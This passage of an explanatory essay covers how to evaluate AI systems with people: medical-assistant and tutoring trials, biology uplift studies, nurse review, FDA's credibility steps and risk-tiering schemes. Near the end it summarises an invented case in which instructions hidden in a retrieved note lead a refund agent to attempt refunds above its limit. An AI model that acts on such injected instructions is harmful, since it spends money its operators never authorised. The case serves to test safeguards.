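The system's own score appears in neither term.

### Good advice that patients didn't use

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors helped write ten short scenarios, on conditions from the common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader should consider in each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each person answered at most two scenarios,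 giving 600 responses per group.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

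In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people told them too little. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Even when a relevant condition had come up, many participants left it out of their answers.

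*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) attributes 12 points of the 61-point drop in correctly naming conditions to how patients phrase their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation and 30 to what patients do with the advice. A developer can work on the first two with recordings of real conversations, but has to observe people to learn about the third.

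The 61-point gap probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct, and participants listed 1.33 conditions on average while the models had mentioned 2.21. The gap was only about 12 points for the course of action, which matters more to a patient. The participants were also imagining an illness rather than experiencing one. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users would do better too. The study is strong evidence that a high score alone doesn't establish a benefit to the public, but weak evidence about how much a model released this autumn would help patients.

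For the clinics, the incomplete descriptions are the most worrying finding. Suppose a patient asks for stronger headache tablets and doesn't mention that the pain came on within seconds. The assistant will mark the message as routine, and so will a nurse who labels it afterwards, because neither can see what the patient left out. A test that replays stored messages would count this as a success.

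### The same question asked about harm

When the concern is misuse, it is reassuring if people achieve less with a model than its knowledge would allow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such help carries over to a physical laboratory.

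Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

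The difference is not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily produce a gap this large even if the models had no effect. That doesn't show that they had none. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for 18.8% of people to succeed without the models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1, which is inside the interval. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

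Other measurements suggest that the models helped modestly. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

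The trial is stronger evidence about the absolute success rate than about the difference. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, far below the 40.4% the team had planned for. Few such novices would therefore have finished in eight weeks, even with the models of that summer and a fully equipped laboratory. But a determined attacker may have more time, more skill with AI or better tools than a paid volunteer, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Developers have also released much stronger models since, so the result cannot support a claim that today's models give novices little help.

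### Three tutor trials with different results

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 show how much the setting can matter. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of an assistant at the University of Maryland. All three give effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

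| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates of 30 instructors |
| How they used AI | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it | By choice, during daily remedial practice | By choice, on the course website |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | Similar courses without the assistant |
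| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Uptake | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | District maths test | Course grades |
| Effect of assignment | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD within the same course; −0.29 SD overall |

All of these estimates are uncertain. The interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, and neither the combined two-year estimate for Tennessee nor the overall estimate for Maryland is statistically significant at the 5% level.

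One plausible explanation for the differences is who organises the use. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the questions, put pupils to work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, whereas students in Maryland could forget the assistant existed. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which nearly half of the elementary pupils assigned to use an AI literacy platform by themselves never opened it, even though they had time set aside for it. Adding a human helper increased use but, according to Oreopoulos and Low, did not raise achievement, so getting students to use a tool may not be enough.

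A tutor also has more to add where students would otherwise get less help. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while pupils in the Tennessee comparison group already had small-group teaching and maths software.

The tools also behaved differently. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Maryland's assistant could do this too, but only two instructors ended the semester with that mode on, and students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests. Ready answers may have replaced some of the students' own work. But in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke report an experiment with 334 university students in which those with unrestricted access to a tutor scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read by themselves first.

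University teaching itself is unlikely to be the problem. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools to suit their courses, and learning improved.

The three trials cannot separate these explanations, because country, age, subject, tool, comparison group and outcome all changed at once. Each trial also tested an AI tool combined with other resources. Pupils in Sierra Leone got Gemini, shared devices and carefully structured lessons. Pupils in Tennessee got the tutor and Khan Academy's exercises, and their gains resemble those that other researchers have estimated for the exercises alone. A third group with the exercises but no tutor would have helped separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises.

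Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out a further problem with the Maryland result. If only 15% of students used the assistant and the whole effect came through use, users' grades would have had to fall by 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 SD, on average, which is hardly believable. Perhaps having the assistant available changed how instructors taught or how students who never opened it behaved, or perhaps 30 instructors were too few for random assignment to balance differences in how they teach and mark. The negative result is therefore poor evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning.

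Someone quoting such a trial also has to choose between the effect on everyone assigned to the system and the effect on those who took part. Khan, the founder and chief executive of Khan Academy, the non-profit that makes the tutor, prefers the second for Tennessee in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure is an implied 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation, and it suits a claim about pupils who stay in remedial classes all year. A school district deciding whether to buy the programme should expect something closer to 0.06 to 0.08 SD per pupil assigned, because some pupils will leave those classes during the year.

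### Testing human review

The clinics could have a nurse read every reply before it goes out. This is a safeguard like any other, and how well it works depends on how often the nurse notices a mistake. If the assistant misses a share m of urgent messages and nurses catch a share c of those misses, then

share of urgent messages that nobody catches = m × (1 − c)

The assistant misses 5% of about 20 urgent messages a day, or about one a day. If nurses catch 90% of the misses, one gets through every ten days. If they catch half, one gets through every two days. The clinics have to measure the catch rate, c, on messages the assistant missed, because a message that misleads the assistant may also mislead nurses.

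Data from Bean and colleagues give a rough estimate of how well untrained people filter a model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If the participants took all of their answers from the model, they kept about 69% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones.

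Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which even doctors gained little or nothing from using AI. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and doctors using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors working without one. In both studies, the AI alone outperformed the doctors who were using it. These comparisons measure overall accuracy, so they don't show what share of the AI's errors the doctors caught. But they make it risky to assume that a professional using a model will do at least as well as the better of the two would alone.

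A nurse's task would be harder in one respect, because only one of the about 883 messages the assistant marks as routine each day is urgent. After weeks of sound replies, nurses will probably read them less closely and approve them faster.

The clinics can measure how often nurses catch the assistant's errors by planting some. Over a few weeks, they could mix 100 invented emergencies, each with a wrongly reassuring reply, into the nurses' queue. If the nurses stop 90 of them, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 83% and 94%. The nurses should know that the clinics plant errors but not which messages are invented. This method may slightly overstate the catch rate, because planting five errors a day makes them six times as common as usual, which may keep the nurses more alert. The invented messages should also resemble the assistant's real misses, or the result will apply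 to errors the assistant doesn't make. Until the clinics have measured the catch rate, they have little reason to worry less about the assistant's mistakes just because nurses review its replies.

### Choosing how to test with people

| Method | Cost | Realism | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Computing fees and a few hours | A model guesses how people behave | The system has a particular fault in conversation |
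| Laboratory study | From small payments to months of wages | Real people, artificial stakes | People do better or worse with the system on set tasks |
| Field test | Staff time, privacy protection and some risk to users | Real people in realistic use | People use the system in these ways and meet these problems |
| Randomized trial in use | Months of cooperation from many sites | Real people and real consequences | Using the system changes an outcome in this setting |

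Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model that played the patient, which is a much cheaper way to test. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for the people. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would handle well, and did not predict this at all for naming conditions. A developer can reasonably use simulated patients to find faulty replies before a human sees them, but shouldn't use them to estimate how often real patients will act correctly.

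Laboratory studies vary greatly in cost. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, while Hong and colleagues paid an hourly rate for more than 20,000 hours of laboratory work. The costs differ mostly because the studies test different claims, since a person can read a scenario in minutes but needs weeks to learn to grow cells.

A US government pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) shows what a tester can learn by combining methods. NIST (2025) tested applications for three everyday tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. It used fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing, in which people pursued goals such as planning a meal around their own diet. Annotators judged the conversations, and the people who had taken part filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores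 from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. For one application per task, the annotators' scores were:

| | Fixed prompts | Field testing |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.56 |

Two applications looked riskier once people used them and one looked safer, so no single correction would convert a score on fixed prompts into a score with people. The meal planner may have scored high on fixed prompts because its prompts were unusually awkward, including a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better".

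Users and annotators also disagreed. In field testing, the meal planner's users gave it a lower risk score than the annotators did (2.03 against 3.56), while the television guide's users gave it a higher one (5.00 against 3.58). A satisfaction survey and an expert's check therefore can't replace each other. The experts answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they had to say whether an application had broken its rules. The pilot's field tests were also closer to a laboratory study than to ordinary use, because NIST assigned the tasks and users didn't have to eat the meals they planned.

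### When the model changes before the trial ends

Many developers would object that trials are too slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, developers had replaced the models in the study. A clinic that waited for a trial of each new version would never have trial evidence about the version it was using.

One way to deal with model updates is to run shorter trials and let the model change during them. The trial in Sierra Leone lasted about nine weeks, including staggered starts, and Google updated Gemini from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro during it. Google presents this as realistic, since any classroom would have received the same update. But nobody can attribute the gain to either version, so the result supports a claim about lessons built around Gemini in late 2025. That may be more useful than a claim about one version to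 a school deciding whether to adopt such lessons.

Another approach is to keep a trial running permanently. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. It added new AI tutors as they became available. Testing another model takes much less work once the recruitment, tests and comparison groups exist. In a separate study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of AI-written lesson plans. Such comparisons might be a quick way to check new models, but they measure experts' preferences rather than students' learning.

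Human habits may also change more slowly than models. Long before language models, only a small share of students used educational software as directed, which researchers call the "five percent problem". If a trial shows that students ignore an AI tutor, the result is likely to remain informative after an update, unless the update changes how the tutor gets their attention. Findings that depend on a model's limits become outdated sooner. Many of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at molecular cloning partly because the models suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and a better model could fix that within months.

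Speed matters less if a decision that would be hard to reverse can wait for a trial. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Maryland's provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Raman and colleagues suggest testing in stages, using real conversations to fix what they can and saving behavioural studies and trials for the most important assumptions about people.

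After the replay and the planted errors, the clinics could introduce the assistant at a randomly chosen half of their sites, with nurses still reading every reply, and compare how soon urgent patients get care in the two halves. Eight weeks would bring about 1,120 urgent messages. But if the group has ten sites, each half has only five, and one unusually well-run clinic could determine the result. Starting the assistant at each site on a randomly chosen date would help, because the group could then also compare each clinic with its own earlier performance.

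## Deciding how much evidence the consequences demand

The clinics can now estimate how well the assistant will sort their own messages, with their own staff. They still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and that depends on how serious the consequences would be if they were wrong.

Suppose that after all their testing, the clinics are 95% confident that the assistant misses no more than one urgent message in 20. They are considering two uses. In the first, the assistant counts urgent messages for the monthly staffing plan. This saves 10 hours of staff time a month if the claim is true, but staff spend 20 hours repairing bad rotas if it is false. In the second, the assistant works alone, so nobody reads the 883 messages a day that it marks as routine. Not reading them saves about 440 hours a month, at a minute each. If the claim is false, patients come to harm that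 the clinics would spend 20,000 hours of staff time to prevent.

Let p be the chance that the claim is false, B the benefit if it is true and L the loss if it is false. Then

expected gain = (1 − p) × B − p × L

Staffing plan: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = +8.5 hours

Working alone: 0.95 × 440 − 0.05 × 20,000 = −582 hours

Acting on a claim is worthwhile only if p, the probability that it is wrong, is below B/(B + L), where B is the benefit if the claim is right and L is the loss if it is wrong. This threshold is 33% for the staffing plan and about 2.2% for working alone, so the clinics' 5% doubt is low enough for the first use but too high for the second. If more testing reduced that doubt to 2%, the second use would just become worthwhile.

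The 20,000 hours is a judgement, and the answer depends on it. If the figure were 5,000 hours, the clinics could tolerate 8% doubt and let the assistant work alone today. Testing the assistant won't settle the right number of hours, so the clinics need to debate it openly before anyone has a result to defend.

The loss also has parts that respond to different remedies. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, writes the expected loss from failures as

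E[L] = P(F) × P(H|F) × E[S|H, F]

Here F is a failure, H is harm that follows from it after the safeguards have acted, and S is the severity of that harm. The assistant fails about once a day by missing an urgent message. A nurse who catches 90% of the misses cuts the middle factor, the probability that a miss leads to harm, to a tenth or less, but doesn't make a missed stroke any less serious.

Srivastava, an independent researcher, warns that this formula leaves out harm that occurs when everything works as intended, such as when a correct reply persuades a patient not to mention a new symptom. Srivastava also warns that an average can look small even when a disaster is possible. A software fault that sent all 20 of a day's urgent messages to the routine pile would barely change the expected loss if it were rare enough, so Srivastava wants a separate assessment of whether the organisation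 could withstand such a day. Srivastava also refuses to put a price on harms such as injury and add them to financial losses, and would presumably object to the 20,000 hours.

### FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) turns the same principle into a procedure for drug companies that use an AI model to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA adapted the core of the procedure from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices and illustrated the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs.

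Step 1 is to state the question the model will help answer. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some of them were at low risk, and the company now wants to know which participants it can send home after dosing. Drug B is an injection that comes in vials holding several doses, and its manufacturer wants to know whether each vial contains the right volume.

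Step 2 is to define the context of use. For Drug A, a model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and the decision is based only on that prediction. For Drug B, a model checks images of every vial, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before releasing it.

Step 3 is to assess the *model risk*, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision with a bad outcome. Model risk combines *model influence*, which is how much the decision rests on the model relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

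| | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | High, because the model alone decides | High, because a participant could have the reaction at home without proper treatment | High |
| Drug B | Low, because the manufacturer also measures a sample | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors | Medium |

The influence and consequence ratings are independent. FDA tells companies to rate the consequence of the overall decision "irrespective of how modeling is used". The manufacturer of Drug B can therefore count its sampling when it rates influence, but not when it rates consequence. If it could count the sampling in both, it might rate a wrong dose as minor because the sampling would probably catch it, and end up with a low risk rating.

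FDA's rating of the model's influence for Drug B is too low for some errors. If a fifth of the vials in a batch are underfilled, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If only one vial in 100 is underfilled, the same sample will include one about 18% of the time. Sampling therefore protects well against a model that fails on whole batches, but a model that occasionally misjudges a single vial has an influence closer to high.

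In step 4, the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible in its context of use. The plan describes the model, the data used to develop it, its training and its evaluation, with a confidence interval for every performance estimate. Test data must be independent of the development data, for example by coming from a different trial or health system. If a person works with the model, the company should evaluate how well they perform together. FDA may ask for very little of this for some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for all of it and more, and set stricter acceptance criteria.

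The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, including any departures from the plan. In step 7, the company or FDA decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. For example, the maker of Drug A could have a doctor review each participant the model selects to go home. That would lower the model's influence, but the company would need evidence about the doctor's reviews, so it may not need much less evidence overall.

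The FDA gives no figures. Companies learn what "more stringent" means for them by discussing the plan with the agency, and the FDA strongly encourages them to do this early. This approach suits a regulator with expert reviewers but is less useful to a clinic that has nobody to ask.

The framework was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also listed it as awaiting a final version. FDA has since issued ten joint principles with the European Medicines Agency, as reported in January (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). Its drug centre also plans guidance on assuring AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions,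 and more*). The pace of FDA's AI plans is uncertain after the departures of the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

### The clinics on FDA's matrix

FDA wrote this matrix for evidence about drugs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is consulting separately on medical devices that use generative AI, so the clinics can apply the matrix only by analogy. Their question is which patients need care today. A patient could die if the answer is wrong, so the consequence is high however the clinics use the assistant.

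In one version, a nurse reads every message and the assistant only suggests an order. The nurse's own reading is the main evidence, so the assistant's influence is low and the risk is medium, as for Drug B. This holds only if nurses form their own view. If they see "routine" at the top of a message before they read it, the assistant may influence them much more than the procedure implies.

In the other version, a nurse reads only the 117 flagged messages. The assistant's influence on those is again low, but it decides alone on the other 883, which include any urgent message it missed. The clinics should therefore rate the whole arrangement as high risk.

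They might hope to reach medium risk by copying Drug B more closely and having a nurse spot-check 50 of the 883 messages each day, but this would protect hardly any individual patients. On a typical day one of the 883 is urgent, and the nurse has about a 6% chance of picking it. Over a month the spot checks would find one or two missed emergencies, which would help the clinics notice if the assistant got much worse. Sampling works for Drug B because the manufacturer can hold back a whole batch when the sample looks wrong, whereas the clinics' patients will already have had their replies by the time a pattern emerges.

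### Integrity levels in engineering

For decades, engineers have required stronger evidence when failure would have worse consequences. They assign an *integrity level* to a safety function or piece of software, and the level determines how strictly they must develop and check it.

| Standard | What sets the level | Levels, from least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in industry | How much the function must reduce a risk | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
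| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and whether the driver can avoid harm | Ordinary quality management, then ASIL A to D |
| DO-178C, for aircraft software | The worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft | E to A |

Under IEC 61508, the safety integrity level (SIL) comes from a calculation. Suppose a reactor without protection would explode about once in 10 years, and the operator will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown must then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed. This requirement falls in SIL 3, which covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Higher levels require stricter design methods and a more independent assessor. At the highest level, the assessor must come from a separate organisation.

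ISO 26262 replaces the calculation with ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. A fault that turns the steering hard at motorway speed can kill, could happen on almost any drive, and leaves the driver little chance to recover, so it gets ASIL D. If nearly all drivers could easily recover, the same severity and exposure would give only ASIL B. FDA's scheme doesn't lower the consequence rating when someone could prevent the harm. Allowing for people's ability to prevent harm is easier to defend for steering than for patient messages, because engineers can measure how drivers respond to a sudden pull on the wheel.

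The aviation standard shows most clearly how much more evidence a higher level requires. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft is Level A and must meet 71 objectives, 30 of which must be checked by someone who didn't do the work. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26 objectives, two of which need this independent check. Tests must run every statement in the program at Level C, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

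These rules assume that people wrote the program from requirements. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts this with machine learning, in which a system infers a function from data. Some of the evidence the rules call for is almost no use for such a system. For example, a few test images may run every statement in a neural network's code, because the same instructions process every image. The network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, so a developer could meet the objective of running every statement and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a runway.

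### Extending the levels to machine learning

Aviation authorities want to keep grading assurance requirements by risk but change the evidence used to meet them. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), proposes matching assurance effort to both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. These two factors are close to FDA's two components. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

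EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have relative to the people who use them. Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels can't replace a rating of the consequences of failure, because a Level 3 system that schedules cabin cleaning could need far less evidence than a Level 1 system that advises a pilot during an emergency.

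For machine learning, EASA wants evidence about data as well as software. Developers have to show that they selected and labelled representative data and that the system performs reliably across its declared operational domain, including in abnormal and borderline conditions.

Most of this is still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. In June, EASA (2026) extended its separate concept paper to Level 3 and to more kinds of AI, and took comments until August. The industry standard meant to fill the gap in DO-178C, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European half of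 the committee, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, its guidance for carmakers, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and on a companion standard about systems that cause harm without any fault, such as a camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, then use their data and tests to argue that the component meets those requirements.

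ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety in general, sorts AI by how a safety system uses it and by whether existing methods can assure it. It separates AI components that make the safety decision from those that engineers used only to design the system and those isolated so that they can't affect safety. If existing standards and other known methods together can't provide the assurance, the report puts the technology in the class that is hardest to assure. Developers can still use such a component if they put a conventional one around it to limit what it does. At the clinics, a simple rule could do this by sending every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse, whatever the assistant decides.

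### What should rise with the stakes

FDA, the engineering standards and Srivastava make broadly the same requirements stricter as the consequences grow. The entries below are suggestions for how those requirements might apply to three uses mentioned earlier, since none of these frameworks covers such a range of uses in detail.

| | Suggesting titles for meeting notes | Ordering messages while a nurse reads them all | Answering routine messages alone |
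|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold | Staff find most titles useful | Nurse and assistant together catch a share of urgent messages fixed in advance | The same, plus a strict limit on dangerous replies that the whole margin of error must meet |
| Realism of tests | A general benchmark or an afternoon's trial | A replay of the clinics' own messages, then observation of nurses at their normal workload | All of that, plus a trial with patients while nurses still read every reply |
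| Independence | The developer's own tests are enough | Clinic staff who do not report to the project's manager | An outside evaluator |
| Proof that safeguards work | None | Nurses' catch rate on planted errors | A measured success rate for every safeguard, confirmed by someone independent |
| Documentation | The product's name and version | The plan, the results and departures from the plan | The full record of data, tests, known failures and who approved the use |
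| Monitoring | Complaints | A monthly sample | Daily counts and a weekly review by a person |

People most often take the fourth row on trust, and Srivastava's main contribution is a scale for assessing it. A safeguard is at L0 if it exists. It reaches L1 if a design review finds that it works independently of the model's judgement, that the model cannot bypass it, and that it fails safely. It reaches L2 if its measured effectiveness under realistic challenges meets a threshold fixed beforehand, and L3 if an independent party has verified that evidence.

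A separate scale describes who produced the evidence. At I0, the people who built or run the system assessed it themselves. At I1, a different team under the same management did. At I2, the assessors belong to the same organisation but answer to separate management, and at I3 they are outsiders with no commercial stake in the result. The scales need to be separate because an outsider can confirm that a safeguard exists without testing it, while an internal team can test it thoroughly.

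At the clinics, a written instruction that nurses must approve every reply is L0. If the software holds each reply until a nurse releases it, the safeguard can reach L1. Suppose nurses then catch 90 of the 100 planted errors, which means their true catch rate is probably at least 83%. If the clinics had already set a threshold of 80%, the safeguard would reach L2. If the threshold were 85%, it would stay at L1, because Srivastava compares the threshold with the low end of the margin of error, here 83%, rather than with the observed 90%.

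Srivastava applies extra rules to severe or irreversible harms. A safeguard counts only at L2 or above, and L3 is expected. The evidence can't all be I0, and whoever approves the system can't be its evaluator or its business owner. A claim with too little evidence is "unresolved", and nobody may approve full deployment while a claim about such a harm is unresolved.

Srivastava gives the invented example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a retrieved note cause it to attempt a refund above its limit. The team then forces 25 such attempts, and a check on the company's server blocks them all. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7%, above the team's maximum acceptable rate of 10%. Independent reviewers later force 60 attempts on an improved check and none gets through, which lowers the upper bound to 6%. Even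 then, the agent gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of requests, because there is no evidence from real use that every unauthorised refund is blocked. Srivastava does not count the 5% restriction as protection, because it reduces the number of customers exposed but not the risk to each of them.

R-BED is untested. Its worked example contains no real data, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that independent studies would have to check, including whether reviewers using the method agree with one another and whether teams can afford to keep the records. Srivastava also says most of the components are standard practice. The scale for safeguards is still worth using, because it takes little effort to ask which of the four levels a vendor's "human oversight" has reached.

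### Tiers in law, banking and AI companies

The EU's AI Act assigns systems to tiers mostly by how they are used. It bans a few practices, imposes demanding duties on *high-risk* uses, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and places few requirements on the rest. The high-risk list includes systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare, so it could well cover the clinics' assistant, depending on how a court interprets "emergency". The assistant could also count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and meet suitable standards of accuracy.

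The clinics could start using the assistant long before these duties apply. According to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect that month postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay changes what a provider must prove by law, but a missed emergency would be just as serious in the meantime.

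American bank regulators let banks judge how *material* each model is, based on its exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies set out this approach in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. For immaterial models, it may be enough to keep a list and watch for changes. Material models need rigorous validation and "effective challenge" from experts with the skill, independence and standing to get things changed. Banks should also consider models together, since models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

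This guidance has two large gaps. It is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a conventional statistical model that estimates whether borrowers will repay but not a chatbot that tells the same borrowers about their options. The regulators expect banks to rely on their general risk management for such systems, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the agencies, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of them. Excluding these systems because they are new is awkward, since a technology with a short record usually needs more evidence at the same stakes.

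The leading AI companies set their tiers by what a model can do, before anyone knows who will use it or for what. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

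A regulator can tell without any testing that a system sorts patients, so it can assign the system a tier first and use that to decide how rigorous the tests must be. But a company has to test a model to find its capability tier, and if the tests are too weak, the company will put the model in a low tier, where nobody demands better tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

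One solution is to assume the higher tier unless tests rule it out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the model didn't need them. This is reasonable by the expected-loss calculation, since missing safeguards could lead to many deaths, while unnecessary ones add some expense and inconvenience.

### Gaming the level

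Any scheme that requires more evidence at higher risk levels gives developers a reason to aim for a lower level. A developer whose high-risk product would need an outside evaluation may save months by describing the product as lower risk.

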